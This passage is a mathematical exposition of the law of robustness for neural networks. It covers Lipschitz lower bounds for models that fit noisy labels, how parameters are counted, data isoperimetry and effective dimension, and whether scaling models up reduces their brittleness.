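With κ = 1 and WJ equal to a trillion, the requirement looks like this for the kinds of labels discussed earlier:

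| Labels and fit | ε | nd/Q must exceed | nd/p must exceed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, fitted exactly | 1 | 262,144 | 8.3 million |
| One label in ten wrong, fitted exactly | 0.36 | 2.0 million | 66 million |
| One label in ten wrong, training error 0.30 | 0.06 | 73 million | 2.5 billion |

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. If the images satisfy isoperimetry with κ = 1, which is a generous assumption, and coin flips of +1 and −1 replace the real labels, Peter's bound exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than 19 parameters. For a network with 1.65 million parameters, like the one Zhang and colleagues trained, the bound is L ≥ 0.003. ImageNet has about 14 million images with about 200,000 numbers each, so its nd is roughly 2.8 trillion. Under the same assumptions, the threshold for a bound above 1 is higher, but still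 only about 340,000 parameters, a fifth of the size of that CIFAR-10 network.

WJ may also exceed a trillion in a deep network. Bubeck and Sellke's general estimate of J grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the logarithm grows in proportion to the depth and the requirements in the last column become stricter.

The explicit bound also has a ceiling that does not depend on model size. With the constant written out, Peter's condition for fitting any noise at all is that Q must exceed nε²/1,024. Substituting this minimum into the bound gives the ceiling, √(d/κ)/16. With κ = 1, the certified value of L is therefore below 2 for d = 1,000 and below 3.5 for d = 3,072 wherever a fit is possible.

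Some of this weakness is easy to remove. The factor of 512², or 262,144, has three sources in Peter's proof. After the splitting and the move to the net, avg(z(f − m)) has to reach only ε/16, which contributes a factor of 16² = 256. The tail bound for that average contributes another 88. The remaining factor of about 11.6 is slack, because the exponent at Peter's threshold is more than 11 times what the union bound needs. Without the slack, the same proof gives 1/150 instead of 1/512, which raises the limit on CIFAR-10 from 19 parameters to a little over 200.

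Sharper inequalities could improve the other two factors, and the much larger exponent for exact fits to coin flips suggests there is room for improvement. But the constant κ is unknown for real images, and the logarithm depends on a worst-case estimate of how sensitive the network is to its parameters. The law describes how the smallest possible L scales with n, d and p, but in its present form it does not certify a useful value of L for any specific network of practical size.

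## What counts as a parameter

In the proof, p stands in for the logarithm of the number of different functions a model can represent, because each parameter adds a fixed amount to that logarithm. The amount depends on how far a parameter can range (W) and how strongly it affects the output (J), and is about 32 when WJ is a trillion and ε is 1. If a parameter can take astronomically many distinguishable values, the number of parameters tells us almost nothing about how many functions the model can represent.

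### One number that indexes every function

Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model with a single parameter can approximate every function with a given Lipschitz constant on a bounded region. If small errors are allowed, a finite set of functions is enough to approximate them all, and these can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The parameter a is the number of the function, and the model blends two neighbouring functions when a falls between whole numbers. This model has p = 1, its output changes gradually with a, and it can fit any data that a smooth function can fit.

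The exact theorem still holds for this model because a has to range over the whole list. For the earlier coin-flip example with L = 2, a would have to run up to a number with more than a million digits. The digits of a contain all the information that another model spreads over many parameters. To rule this out, the informal version of the law requires every parameter to be at most polynomial in n and d, meaning smaller than some fixed power of them.

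This loophole doesn't apply to real networks, because a computer stores each parameter with limited precision. With 16 bits per parameter, a model has at most 2^(16p) settings, so log N is at most about 11p. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem for finite lists of functions then applies directly, and the calculation no longer involves W or J.

### A three-layer counterexample

Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network that violates the law when the size of its weights is unlimited. The law can therefore fail for ordinary network layouts, as well as for artificial models like a numbered list of functions.

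The inputs are random points on the sphere, and each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signs of the d coordinates divide the sphere into 2^d regions. If the number of examples n is at most 2^d/100, most examples are alone in their region, so a function that takes the right value on each region fits most of the labels. Bubeck and Sellke let the function change gradually within a thin strip along each boundary, where some coordinate is smaller than 1/(100 d^(3/2)) in magnitude. The strips cover at most a tenth of the sphere. Each is at least 1/(50 d^(3/2)) wide, so a slope of 100 d^(3/2) is enough to get from −1 to +1.

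There are 2^(2^d) ways to assign values to the regions, and each gives one function. By a classical theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold, every continuous function of d variables can be written as a two-layer network whose activation is tailored to that function. Bubeck and Sellke place the activations for all these functions on separate stretches of the number line and join them into one activation. A neuron's bias then selects the stretch it uses. The third layer contains the only adjustable parameter, a. When a equals a whole number ℓ, this layer switches on network ℓ and switches off the others.

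With high probability, some value of the single parameter a reproduces at least three quarters of the labels exactly, and the Lipschitz constant L is of order d^(3/2) regardless of the number of examples n. With p = 1, the law's formula would require L to be of order √(nd), which is exponentially large in d when n is close to 2^d/100.

In 20 dimensions, the construction handles about 10,000 examples, and a can be up to about 316,000 digits long. Bubeck and Sellke note that a shorter list of about n × 2^n random functions also works. For 10,000 examples, this shortens a to about 3,000 decimal digits, or 10,000 binary digits, about one per label.

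The counterexample proves that three-layer networks need some limit on their weights for the law to hold for every activation. The activation it uses is so complicated that Bubeck and Sellke could not describe it explicitly. They left open whether a similar construction exists for ReLU networks.

### Why two-layer networks are different

The 2020 conjecture placed no limit on the weights of a two-layer network. An early partial proof did need one. Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, showed that a two-layer network with k neurons that fits random labels has

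L ≥ (c/(AB)) √(n/k)

where A limits the length of the vector of output weights and B limits the length of each neuron's vector of input weights. They argue that such limits are mild in practice, because standard training methods keep weights from growing too large. But the bound weakens as the weights grow, and known smooth fits have large weights. The sum of caps described earlier has n output weights of +10 or −10, so A is 10√n. For 10,000 examples this divides the bound by 1,000.

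Shmalo's preprint of July 2026 removes the limit for piecewise-linear activations, whose graphs consist of straight pieces joined at kinks. The ReLU has one kink, at zero. For a ReLU network with k neurons that fits the labels to at least ε below the noise level, the bound is

L ≥ cε √( n / (q log(Cqnd/ε)) ), with q = k + 1

and the weights do not appear in it. The logarithm is the only loss compared with the conjecture.

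The covering argument of the previous section needs a finite net of parameter settings, and with unlimited weights no finite net exists. Shmalo instead constructs a net of functions, after rewriting each network in a standard form. A ReLU neuron is zero on one side of a hyperplane and slopes on the other side, so the network's output has a kink along that hyperplane. The neuron's contribution can be written as

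α ReLU(u · x − t)

where u has length 1, t gives the position of the hyperplane, and α is the change in slope across it. Neurons with the same hyperplane merge into one. For example, a neuron with α = 1,000,001 and another with α = −1,000,000 become a single neuron with α = 1, so huge weights that cancel exactly disappear from the description.

The key step is to show that kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. Two different hyperplanes either never meet or cross in a set of lower dimension, as two walls of a room meet in a line. Every neuron's hyperplane therefore contains a point that lies on no other neuron's hyperplane. Close to that point, all the other neurons are linear, so crossing the hyperplane there at a right angle changes the slope of the output from β to β + α. Both slopes must lie between −L and L, so α has magnitude at most 2L.

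Suppose two neurons have coefficients of 10,000 and −10,000 on parallel hyperplanes 0.001 apart. Their contributions add up to a constant 10 beyond both hyperplanes, but the slope between the hyperplanes is 10,000, so a smooth function cannot have large coefficients that cancel in this way.

A similar bound holds on the sphere in three or more dimensions. It fails on a circle, where each hyperplane meets the circle at only two isolated points, and Shmalo gives an example of four neurons whose kinks cancel there. In the cases the theorem covers, a function with a small L can be written in a standard form with bounded coefficients, whatever the original weights were. About d bounded numbers describe each neuron, so there is a finite net, and the logarithm of its size is of order kd, up to a logarithmic factor. The union bound then works much as before.

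Smooth activations defeat this argument. Take two neurons that together compute

(ψ(u · x + η) − ψ(u · x)) / η

where ψ is the activation and η is a small number. As η shrinks, the coefficients 1/η grow without limit, but the function itself settles down to the slope of ψ and can remain perfectly smooth. For any activation with a bounded slope, Shmalo does prove the conjecture for exact fits by networks with one, two or three neurons, as long as n exceeds d by more than a logarithmic factor and, with three neurons, d is not extremely small. Most cases with more neurons remain open for smooth activations, and nobody knows whether the logarithm in the ReLU result is necessary. Shmalo states that generative AI tools sped up the drafting and revision of the preprint and that the author then reviewed all the proofs.

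### Shared weights and depth

Image networks are usually built from convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights and a bias. On a CIFAR-10 image, 64 such filters produce 65,536 outputs, one per filter and position, from 1,792 parameters. A fully connected layer with the same number of outputs would have about 201 million parameters.

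Bubeck and Sellke count a shared weight once, and the number of places where it appears affects the law's lower bound on L only through a logarithm. Sharing weights raises this bound because the layer can represent far fewer functions than it could if each connection had its own weight.

Shmalo's theorem gives a much weaker result for these layers because its bound depends on the number of kinks, and each filter has a different hyperplane at every position. For example, a two-layer network with the 64 filters above and a separate output weight for each of the 65,536 outputs has about 67,000 parameters. If we treat 50,000 images as generic data and ignore constants and logarithms, counting parameters gives L ≥ 48, while counting kinks gives an uninformative L ≥ 0.9.

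Depth affects the bound through J, the sensitivity of the output to the parameters. A small change to a weight in an early layer passes through every later layer, and each layer may amplify it. In the worst case, log J therefore grows in proportion to the number of layers D, and the law becomes

L ≥ √(nd/(Dp))

up to constants and the remaining logarithms. Taken literally, this suggests spending parameters on depth instead of width, since with 100 layers the lower bound is ten times smaller.

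But most of this factor comes from a pessimistic estimate. Let M be the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a vector, counting any factor below 1 as 1. Bubeck and Sellke show that log M can replace D in the formula. If each of 100 layers stretches vectors by at most 1.1, M is about 13,800 and log M is only 9.5. M is also an upper bound on L, so a deep network could gain the full factor of D only if its true Lipschitz constant were exponentially smaller than M. Bubeck and Sellke know of no example that attains the bound this way.

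Husain and Balle draw a stronger conclusion about depth. If B now limits the sum of the absolute weights entering each neuron, their bound for D layers is

L ≥ c√n / (2B)^D

With B = 1 and ten layers, the denominator is 1,024. They interpret this to mean that deep networks need far fewer parameters to be robust, and that a smooth fit needs on the order of log n layers. But a lower bound that falls with depth does not show that deep networks can reach it, and limited precision is a reason to doubt that they can without more parameters. With 16 binary digits per parameter, log N is at most 11p at any depth, so depth can improve on √(nd/p) by at most a constant factor.

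### Sparse and distilled networks

A sparse network is one in which most weights are zero. For networks with at most s non-zero weights out of p, Bubeck and Sellke replace p log(1 + 60WJ/ε) in the theorem with

s log( p(1 + 60WJ/ε) )

Each non-zero weight now contributes an amount for its value and a further log p for its position. Suppose 50,000 of a million weights are non-zero, with WJ again a trillion and ε = 1. Each non-zero weight then contributes about 31.7 for its value and 13.8 for its position. The total is 2.3 million, compared with 31.7 million for the dense network. Keeping 5% of the weights therefore reduces the total to about 7% of the dense network's, and the lower bound on L becomes 3.7 times larger.

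Distillation is another way to get a small network, in which one trains a large network and then trains a small one to imitate its outputs. Under the law, the small network cannot inherit the large one's smoothness if it still fits the original labels below the noise level, because the bound applies to every setting of the small network's parameters at once, however training arrived at it.

If the small network instead consists of weights selected from the large one, the size of the large network enters through the term log p. Even for a trillion weights, that term is only 27.6. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that the large network would have to be exponentially large to make a real difference.

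### The information in a pruning mask

Pruning means removing weights from a network by setting them to zero. A mask, which is a list of p zeros and ones, records which weights remain. If someone chooses the mask before seeing the data, the pruned network is just a small network. If the mask depends on the data, the choice of which weights to keep is also learned.

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, turn this observation into an effective parameter count:

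p_eff = I(mask; data) + s log₂(1 + 60WJ/ε)

Here s is the expected number of remaining weights, and I is the mutual information, the average number of binary digits that the data reveal about the mask. I is zero if the mask is chosen without the data. They prove a version of the law with p_eff in place of p and a weaker dependence on the probability of failure. Like the original, this version applies only to models that fit the data with error below the noise level. They note that this excludes large language models trained on each example only once.

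Kumar and colleagues wanted to explain a puzzle about pruning. A large network contains small subnetworks, known as lottery tickets, that can be trained from their initial weights to match the full network's accuracy. The standard way to find them is iterative magnitude pruning, which trains the full network, removes the smallest weights, resets the others to their initial values and repeats. Training the full network first means that this method doesn't save computation, but methods that try to choose the mask (which weights to keep) before training barely outperform random pruning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a mask found by training carries a lot of information about the data, so the pruned network has more effective parameters than remaining weights.

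How much the mask matters in practice depends on how much information the weights themselves carry. If 5% of a million weights remain, the mask can carry at most about 286,000 binary digits, or 5.7 per remaining weight. In the formula, with WJ equal to a trillion and ε = 1, each remaining weight counts for about 46 binary digits, so even the most informative mask raises the effective count by only an eighth and lowers the bound on L by about 6%. If each weight carried only two binary digits of information about the data, the same mask would nearly quadruple the count. Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the ratio between the two counts grows without limit as pruning becomes more extreme, but this ignores the logarithm attached to each weight.

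The result still applies if someone finds a good mask by brute force. Trying enormous numbers of masks on the data and keeping the best one puts information about the data into the mask, even if the full network is never trained. A high effective parameter count isn't enough for a smooth fit, however. A mask that encoded the training set would have plenty of mutual information with it but might be useless for prediction.

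Kumar and colleagues also tested how much noise a pruned network can memorize. In one experiment, they trained small networks on 30 random 30-dimensional inputs with coin-flip labels and averaged the results over 250 networks and datasets. With the same number of remaining weights, networks from iterative magnitude pruning memorized more of the labels than networks pruned before training. They found a similar pattern for clothing images with added noise and for noisy CIFAR-10 data. For a network with only 21 parameters and six training examples, they could estimate the mutual information directly, and it was higher for masks found through training.

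These results fit the theory, but memorization is an indirect measure of the information in a mask. The experiments do not rule out that training also selects masks that leave a network easier to train, which would produce the same pattern.

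## What the data must be like

The factor d in the law of robustness comes entirely from isoperimetry, the property that slowly changing functions are nearly constant on most of the data. For data without this property, a smooth fit may need far fewer than nd parameters.

### Distributions with isoperimetry

Besides the sphere and the Gaussian used so far, Bubeck and Sellke list uniform data on a cube of diameter 1. In d dimensions, its sides have length 1/√d, so in 1,000 dimensions each coordinate stays within a range of about 0.03. A slowly changing function can be far from its average only if many coordinates shift it in the same direction at once, which is rare.

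Isoperimetry still holds after moderate changes to the data, such as adding a small independent random vector to Gaussian data or applying any transformation that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor s. Peter notes that such a transformation multiplies κ, the constant that measures how tightly functions concentrate, by at most s². Isoperimetry also holds on manifolds (curved surfaces of any dimension) with enough positive curvature. The sphere is the simplest example.

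Data that fall into separate clusters do not satisfy isoperimetry. Suppose half of the inputs lie near one point and half lie near another point a distance of 1 away. A function that is −1 on one cluster and +1 on the other can have a Lipschitz constant L of about 2, yet its value at every input differs from its average of zero by 1. The definition allows this only if d/κ is at most about 5.5, however many coordinates the inputs have.

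### Mixtures

The function in this example still doesn't fit any noise, because it is constant on each cluster while the noisy labels vary within each cluster. Bubeck and Sellke therefore prove the law for mixtures as well. Each component of the mixture has to satisfy isoperimetry with the same κ, but the components can lie anywhere. The proof compares the function with its average on each component instead of on all the data.

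This works only if there are far fewer components than examples. Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and each of k components contains n/k examples. By chance, the labels within a component average about √(k/n) above or below zero. A function that outputs +1 or −1 on each component to match the sign of that average has a correlation of about √(k/n) with the labels. For 10,000 examples in 100 components, this is 0.1. If every example had its own component, the correlation would be 1, and the function would fit all the noise without being steep inside any component.

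With k components, the theorem's condition on the number of examples therefore becomes

10,000 × k log(8k/δ) ≤ nε²

If the labels are coin flips, the model fits them exactly (ε = 1), and the allowed failure probability δ is 0.1, the data can have at most one component with 50,000 examples and at most 149 with 14 million.

### Effective dimension

Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. A common hypothesis is that they lie near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The manifold's dimension is called the intrinsic dimension of the data.

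The definition of isoperimetry contains d and κ only through the ratio d/κ, so this ratio serves as the dimension in the law. For example, functions on a 40-dimensional sphere of radius 1 inside a space of 1,000 pixels concentrate as they would in 40 dimensions, so κ is about 25 and d/κ is about 40. A smooth fit then takes about 40 parameters per example instead of 1,000. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a theorem of Mikhael Gromov extends this to any manifold whose Ricci curvature is everywhere at least on the order of its dimension. On such manifolds, the law provably holds with the intrinsic dimension in place of d.

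The size of the sphere also matters. Distances on a sphere of radius r are r times as long as on the unit sphere, so a function with Lipschitz constant L varies only as much as a function with constant rL would on the unit sphere. Replacing L by rL in the definition is equivalent to replacing d by d/r², so a 10-dimensional sphere of radius 0.1 behaves as if it had 1,000 dimensions. Shrinking an entire dataset only changes its scale and doesn't make any model more or less robust. But if the data consist of small, distant components, a model that fits the noise has to do so inside each component, where the examples are close together.

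### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

Estimates of the intrinsic dimension, m, commonly use distances between neighbouring examples. The volume of a ball in m dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power m. So if the data are evenly spread near an example, the probability that its second-nearest neighbour is more than x times as far away as its nearest is x^(−m). The median ratio of the two distances is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.02 in forty. Measuring this ratio at many examples gives an estimate of m.

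The method assumes that neighbouring examples are close enough for the data to be spread roughly evenly over the distance between them, which is hard to achieve when the dimension m is large. If 14 million examples filled a 40-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly, an example near the centre would still be about 0.66 from its nearest neighbour.

Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of effective dimension by Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) and by Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021). Both groups put MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, at slightly more than 10 dimensions. Pope and colleagues put ImageNet, whose images each contain about 200,000 numbers, at about 40. But for their own prediction about ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension of about a hundredth of that number, or roughly 2,000. This makes the predicted number of parameters 50 times larger than it would be with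 Pope and colleagues' estimate.

Both figures could be right. Shrinking a dataset leaves the ratios between neighbour distances unchanged, but it raises the effective dimension in the law. A 40-dimensional component with a radius of 0.14 would have an effective dimension of about 2,000. Converting an intrinsic dimension into a number of parameters therefore requires knowing the size and shape of the components.

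### Arbitrary bounded data

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop isoperimetry and assume only that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. A function with Lipschitz constant L can then differ from its average by at most 2L, and this alone gives a weak form of concentration. It amounts to isoperimetry with d/κ = 1/4. The rest of the proof goes through, and every fit below the noise level satisfies

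L ≥ (ε/32) √(n/Q), with Q = p log(36WJ/ε) + log(2/δ)

where W is again the range of the parameters and J the sensitivity of the output to them. Up to constants and logarithms, this is √(n/p), so the factor d is gone.

The result constrains smoothness very little, because the bound is roughly trivial wherever a fit is possible. Peter's minimum Q for fitting any noise at all is about nε²/1,024. Substituting it into the bound gives an L of about 1, which any function needs to fit both +1 and −1 inside the ball.

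Wu and colleagues present it as a proof of the 2020 conjecture for networks whose weights are not too large. But the conjectured bound for a network with k neurons is √(n/k). Such a network has about kd parameters, so √(n/p) is weaker by a factor of √d.

For some data, fewer parameters are enough, though a weaker lower bound doesn't by itself show this. Suppose every input is one of a billion fixed points, chosen at random from the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions. The points are almost certainly all more than 1 apart. To fit 10,000 examples with coin-flip labels, a model can store two numbers per example, the input's position in the list of points and its label, and place a bump of radius 0.5 at that point. The examples are probably all different, so the model fits them exactly with L = 2 and 20,000 parameters. The law for uniform data on the sphere would require around 10 million. A position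 in the list takes only 30 binary digits, so no parameter holds an unreasonable amount of information. The theorem doesn't cover these data because they are a mixture of a billion components, far more than it allows.

### Crowding

Wu and colleagues also prove a bound that contains no p at all. For any model, any number of parameters and any data in the unit ball, a fit below the noise level has L of at least order ε n^(1/d). The reason is that a ball has limited room. If every two of n inputs are at least s apart, balls of radius s/2 around them don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + s/2. Comparing volumes gives

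n (s/2)^d ≤ (1 + s/2)^d, and hence s ≤ 2 / (n^(1/d) − 1)

Some pair of inputs must therefore be at least this close. Setting that pair aside and repeating the argument gives another close pair, and this can continue as long as most of the inputs remain. If each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, some of these pairs almost certainly have opposite labels, and a function that fits the data exactly must change by 2 between the two inputs in such a pair.

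The table below gives the numbers for a million examples. Its last row uses the theorem's explicit constants with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| | d = 10 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| n^(1/d) | 4.0 | 1.01 |
| Largest possible spacing s | 0.67 | 2 (the diameter) |
| L for an exact fit to coin flips, by volumes | at least 3 | at least 1 |
| L by the explicit theorem | at least 0.0045 | at least 0.0013 |

In ten dimensions, no model of any size can fit a million coin-flip labels with an L below about 3. In 1,000 dimensions, a million examples are far too few to crowd the ball, and only the number of parameters limits how smooth the fit can be. The theorem is more general than the volume argument, since it covers any fit below the noise level, but its constants are so poor that for d = 10 its bound exceeds 1 only with about 3 × 10^29 examples.

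The effect also grows slowly with n. In ten dimensions, doubling n^(1/d) takes 1,024 times as many examples. As d grows, a smooth fit becomes impossible only if n grows faster than exponentially in d.

The volume argument depends on the set that the inputs occupy, so for data on a manifold, the relevant dimension is the intrinsic one. When that dimension is low, a smooth fit needs fewer parameters, about m per example on an m-dimensional manifold, but it becomes impossible with enough examples.

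From this bound, Wu and colleagues conclude that more data can hurt robustness, and they suggest using fewer examples or adding coordinates that spread the inputs out. But inputs that lie close together are a problem only for a model that fits the noise. Two nearly identical photographs usually have the same correct label, and a function that gives both that label doesn't have to be steep between them.

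They also prove that a smooth model can predict poorly when it has too few training examples. For the worst-case distribution in 1,000 dimensions, a learner restricted to L = 1 has an expected error at least 0.1 above the noise level unless it sees around 4 × 10^397 examples. In ten dimensions, the same formula gives about 4,800. The proof places the inputs at widely spaced points with arbitrary labels, so the training examples give no information about the labels at other points. Natural images have far more structure.

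### Four extensions

A wide range of assumptions lies between isoperimetry and arbitrary data. Peter's preprint extends the law in four directions, each with a drawback. The figures below assume, as before, that WJ is a trillion.

- **Log-concave data.** These have a density whose logarithm is a concave function, as with exponential distributions or uniform data on any convex body. The bound √(nd/p) survives, weaker by a factor of √(log d), but only if Q is at most 61n, which with ε = 1 means fewer than two parameters per example.
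- **Unequal mixtures.** The components may have different values of κ, and the bound depends on their weighted average instead of the largest. If 99% of the data have κ = 1 and 1% have κ = 100, this makes the bound about seven times larger. The price is a mild condition on the number of examples, which in this case asks for 31 at δ = 0.1, on top of a limit on the number of components like the earlier one.
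- **Vector outputs.** A classifier with K classes has K outputs. The law holds without loss if one measures L for each output and takes the square root of the sum of squares. For the ordinary Lipschitz constant, the bound is weaker by √K, or about 32 for 1,000 classes, unless the noise is independent of the input.
- **Samples from a Markov chain.** Here each input depends on the one before it, as in a time series. The bound is unchanged, but the theorem requires more examples the more slowly the chain forgets its past. Even for a chain that forgets quickly, it allows at most about one parameter per 85,000 examples.

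For log-concave and Markov data, the limits on Q restrict the theorem to models with at most a constant number of parameters per example, so it can't show that a smooth fit takes d times as many. For Markov data, the explicit constants are so strict that at ε = 1 the theorem covers no model large enough to fit the noise, judging by Peter's minimum for independent data. Better constants would loosen these limits, but some limit is unavoidable for log-concave data, because Peter constructs an example in which Q is more than 268 million times n and the bound fails.

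For larger models on data of this kind, Bubeck and Sellke note that their argument gives a weaker result, with L of order n√d/p, under a Poincaré inequality, which log-concave data satisfy. This rules out a smooth fit with far fewer than n√d parameters, so the guaranteed factor is √d instead of d. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, √d is about 55.

The loss of √K also affects ordinary classifiers. If each label is a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the recorded class and zeros elsewhere, the noise is the label minus the average label at that input. Its possible values change with that average, so it can't be independent of the input unless the class probabilities are the same everywhere. Peter leaves open whether the loss is real or only a weakness of the proof.

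### Natural images and text

Real labels contain noise, as the law requires. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that about 3.3% of the data in widely used datasets are mislabelled. If 3.3% of labels of +1 and −1 were flipped at random, the noise level σ² would be 0.13, and the bound for an exact fit would be 0.36 times the bound for coin-flip labels. But this low noise level makes the condition on the number of examples much stricter. Even for a single component, Bubeck and Sellke's theorem would need about 2.7 million examples at δ = 0.1, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. With 14 million images, the theorem would allow three components.

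None of these theorems shows that natural images satisfy isoperimetry. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law applies to such images with some effective dimension. They base this hope on the variety of distributions that satisfy isoperimetry, not on measurements of images.

A rough calculation suggests that d/κ is much smaller than the number of pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 with a typical size of 0.5, and the images are rescaled to length 1, then twice the original average brightness is a function with L = 1. If average brightness typically differs by 0.1 from one image to another, this function varies by 0.2. Isoperimetry limits the mean square of such variation to 4κ/d, so d/κ can be at most 100, whatever the resolution.

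A smooth fit may still need more than 100 parameters per image. Brightness is a single number, and many of the 50,000 images have nearly the same brightness, so a smooth function of brightness can't fit their noise. If images of equal brightness satisfied isoperimetry with a much larger d/κ, a smooth fit might still need many parameters. The theorem can't use this directly, because it takes κ from the slowly changing function that varies most. One could divide the images into groups of similar brightness and treat them as a mixture, but the theorem's limit on the number of components allows very few groups.

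In a more hopeful case, a smooth process generates images from 100 independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 1/100, and stretches distances by at most a factor of 3. By the rule for stretched data, the images would then have an effective dimension of at least 100/9, or about 11. Whether natural images come close to fitting this description, and with what numbers, is an empirical question.

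Text raises a more basic difficulty, because words can't change by a small amount the way pixel values can. Peter observes that the proofs rely on only one property of the inputs, concentration, so they work with any measure of distance, and d becomes a number in the assumption instead of the number of coordinates. Bubeck and Sellke say the main obstacle to using other distances is finding realistic data that satisfy isoperimetry.

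One possible distance between two texts of equal length is the share of positions at which their words differ. If each word were drawn independently, a standard inequality would give isoperimetry with an effective dimension proportional to the length of the text. But the words in real texts depend on one another. For example, the share of French words in a text is a function with L = 1 that is close to 0 on English texts and close to 1 on French ones. A bilingual collection is therefore at best a mixture of isoperimetric components, and differences of subject and style may divide each language into many more.

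## From the theorem to the claim that larger models will be less brittle

The law of robustness gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L of a model that has fitted noise. The claim that current models are brittle because they are too small, and will become less so as they grow, goes well beyond that. It rests on five premises:

1. The law holds for the model and its data.
2. The model fits its training data below the noise level.
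3. The model has fewer than about nd parameters.
4. Its brittleness consists in a large Lipschitz constant.
5. Once a model is large enough for a smooth fit, training finds one.

If the law holds, and a model with far fewer than nd parameters has fitted the noise, then L must be large. If a large L makes the model brittle, then the model's small size explains its brittleness. It doesn't follow that a larger model would be less brittle, because training might not use the extra parameters to produce a smoother function.

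Bubeck and Sellke call their discussion of real data "highly speculative in nature" and admit that it takes "a few leaps of faith". For ImageNet, they raise only the "tantalizing possibility" that robust models do not exist yet because the networks trained for the task are a couple of orders of magnitude too small. In a thread announcing the result, Bubeck (2021) wrote that models for ImageNet would need at least 100 billion parameters "to possibly attain good robust guarantees". When a reader asked whether the largest gradient is the correct notion of adversarial robustness, Bubeck replied that it probably isn't, but that it is a natural and tractable proxy.

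Others have gone further. In early 2022, Quanta Magazine put the stronger conclusion in a headline, *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better*, although the article itself mostly claims only that overparameterization is necessary for robustness. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern (2024) takes the paper's apparent message to be that models must become much larger, and suggests that a language model on the scale of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, might need 100 trillion. Gwern rates confidence in the essay's overall proposal as "unlikely".

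Gwern also credits the paper with a geometric explanation that it doesn't contain. In that explanation, networks divide the input space with boundaries that are too straight, so a small change to an input moves it across one. The paper's proof counts functions, and it applies equally to models with curved boundaries.

### Permitting a smooth fit and producing one

The theorem rules out smooth fits by small models, but it leaves large models free to be as steep as they like. Take the earlier network with one ReLU neuron per example, f(x) = Σ 10 y_i ReLU(x_i · x − 0.9), whose L is at most 10, and change two numbers:

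f(x) = Σ 1,000 y_i ReLU(x_i · x − 0.999)

This network has the same neurons and the same number of parameters, and it fits every label exactly, because 1,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 1. But its L is at least 1,000, because shrinking a training input by a thousandth of its length changes the output from the correct label to zero. With 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions, both networks have about 10 million parameters, and the law's lower bound is about 1 for both.

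The proof does not cover whether training finds the smoother kind of solution. The best evidence so far that it does comes from the random-label experiments of Bubeck and colleagues, where the steepness of the trained networks roughly followed the conjectured bound. In Shmalo's check, however, the measured steepness fell far less than the bound did. Both sets of experiments used small two-layer networks. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024) found that, without adversarial training, larger language models showed only a weak and noisy tendency to resist attacks better.

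Bubeck and Sellke cite several experiments in which larger image networks were much more robust, and they regard the law as theoretical support for that observation, writing that "scale is actually necessary to achieve robustness". But the law proves that small networks can't do well, which is different from observing that large ones do better. It would explain the observed gains only if trained networks stay fairly close to the law's lower bound.

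The gap also limits what experiments can show about the law. A small, smooth model that had fitted noisy labels would contradict the law if the data met the theorem's conditions, but a large, brittle model would not.

### Noise in labels that look clean

The premise that modern image networks fit their training data below the noise level requires that the data contain noise. These networks routinely reach 100% accuracy on their training sets, but that alone does not establish the premise.

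Without noise, the law's formula can be badly wrong. In the earlier example of two clusters, suppose each input's label is +1 or −1 depending on its cluster. A function with an L of about 2 then fits every label, and in 1,000 dimensions it needs only about 1,000 parameters. For 10,000 examples, the formula √(nd/p) gives a minimum L of about 100. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only when the training error is below σ². Here σ² is zero, and training error can't be negative.

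In many real tasks, the label depends mostly on the input and little on chance. A person can read almost every digit in MNIST, so the variance of the label given the image must be very small. Bubeck and Sellke therefore tentatively suggest that σ² could stand for the difficult part of the problem, measured by the error that reasonably good models make on new, unperturbed images. For MNIST that error is a couple of percent, so a model with a training error at or below that level would count as having fitted below the noise level.

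This changes the meaning of σ². In the theorem, σ² is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, so it depends only on the data, but in the suggested reading it also depends on which models people have managed to train. The proof relies on noise that averages zero at every input, whereas a badly written 7 with the correct label contains no randomness, and a better model could learn to read it.

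For smooth models, however, labels don't have to be random to behave like noise. On data with isoperimetry, a function with a small L is nearly constant, so it can't follow labels that vary from one input to the next, whatever rule produces them. Suppose that a fixed rule gives half of the inputs the label +1 and the other half −1. A smooth function differs from its average by only about L/√d at a typical input, taking κ as 1. Unless L is of order √d, its correlation with the labels over the whole distribution is therefore close to zero. To fit the training examples, it would have to match them by luck, and the counting argument limits that luck just as it did for coin flips. An exact fit then has

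L ≥ √(nd/p) or √d, whichever is smaller

up to constants and logarithms, with no noise in the labels.

Bubeck and Sellke expect versions of the law without noise to require analyzing how learning algorithms behave. The counting argument is enough in this case, but the case is narrow, since in a mixture it covers only labels that vary inside a component. If each component has a single correct label, as with the two clusters, a small smooth model may fit all the data. For natural images, nobody knows what the components are.

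The amount of noise also affects how many parameters a smooth fit requires. For an exact fit, ε = σ², and solving the law for p gives

p ≥ σ² nd / L²

up to constants and logarithms. With d = 1,000 and L = 1, this comes to 1,000 parameters per example for coin-flip labels. It falls to 360 if one label in ten is wrong, 40 if one in a hundred is wrong, and 4 if one in a thousand is wrong.

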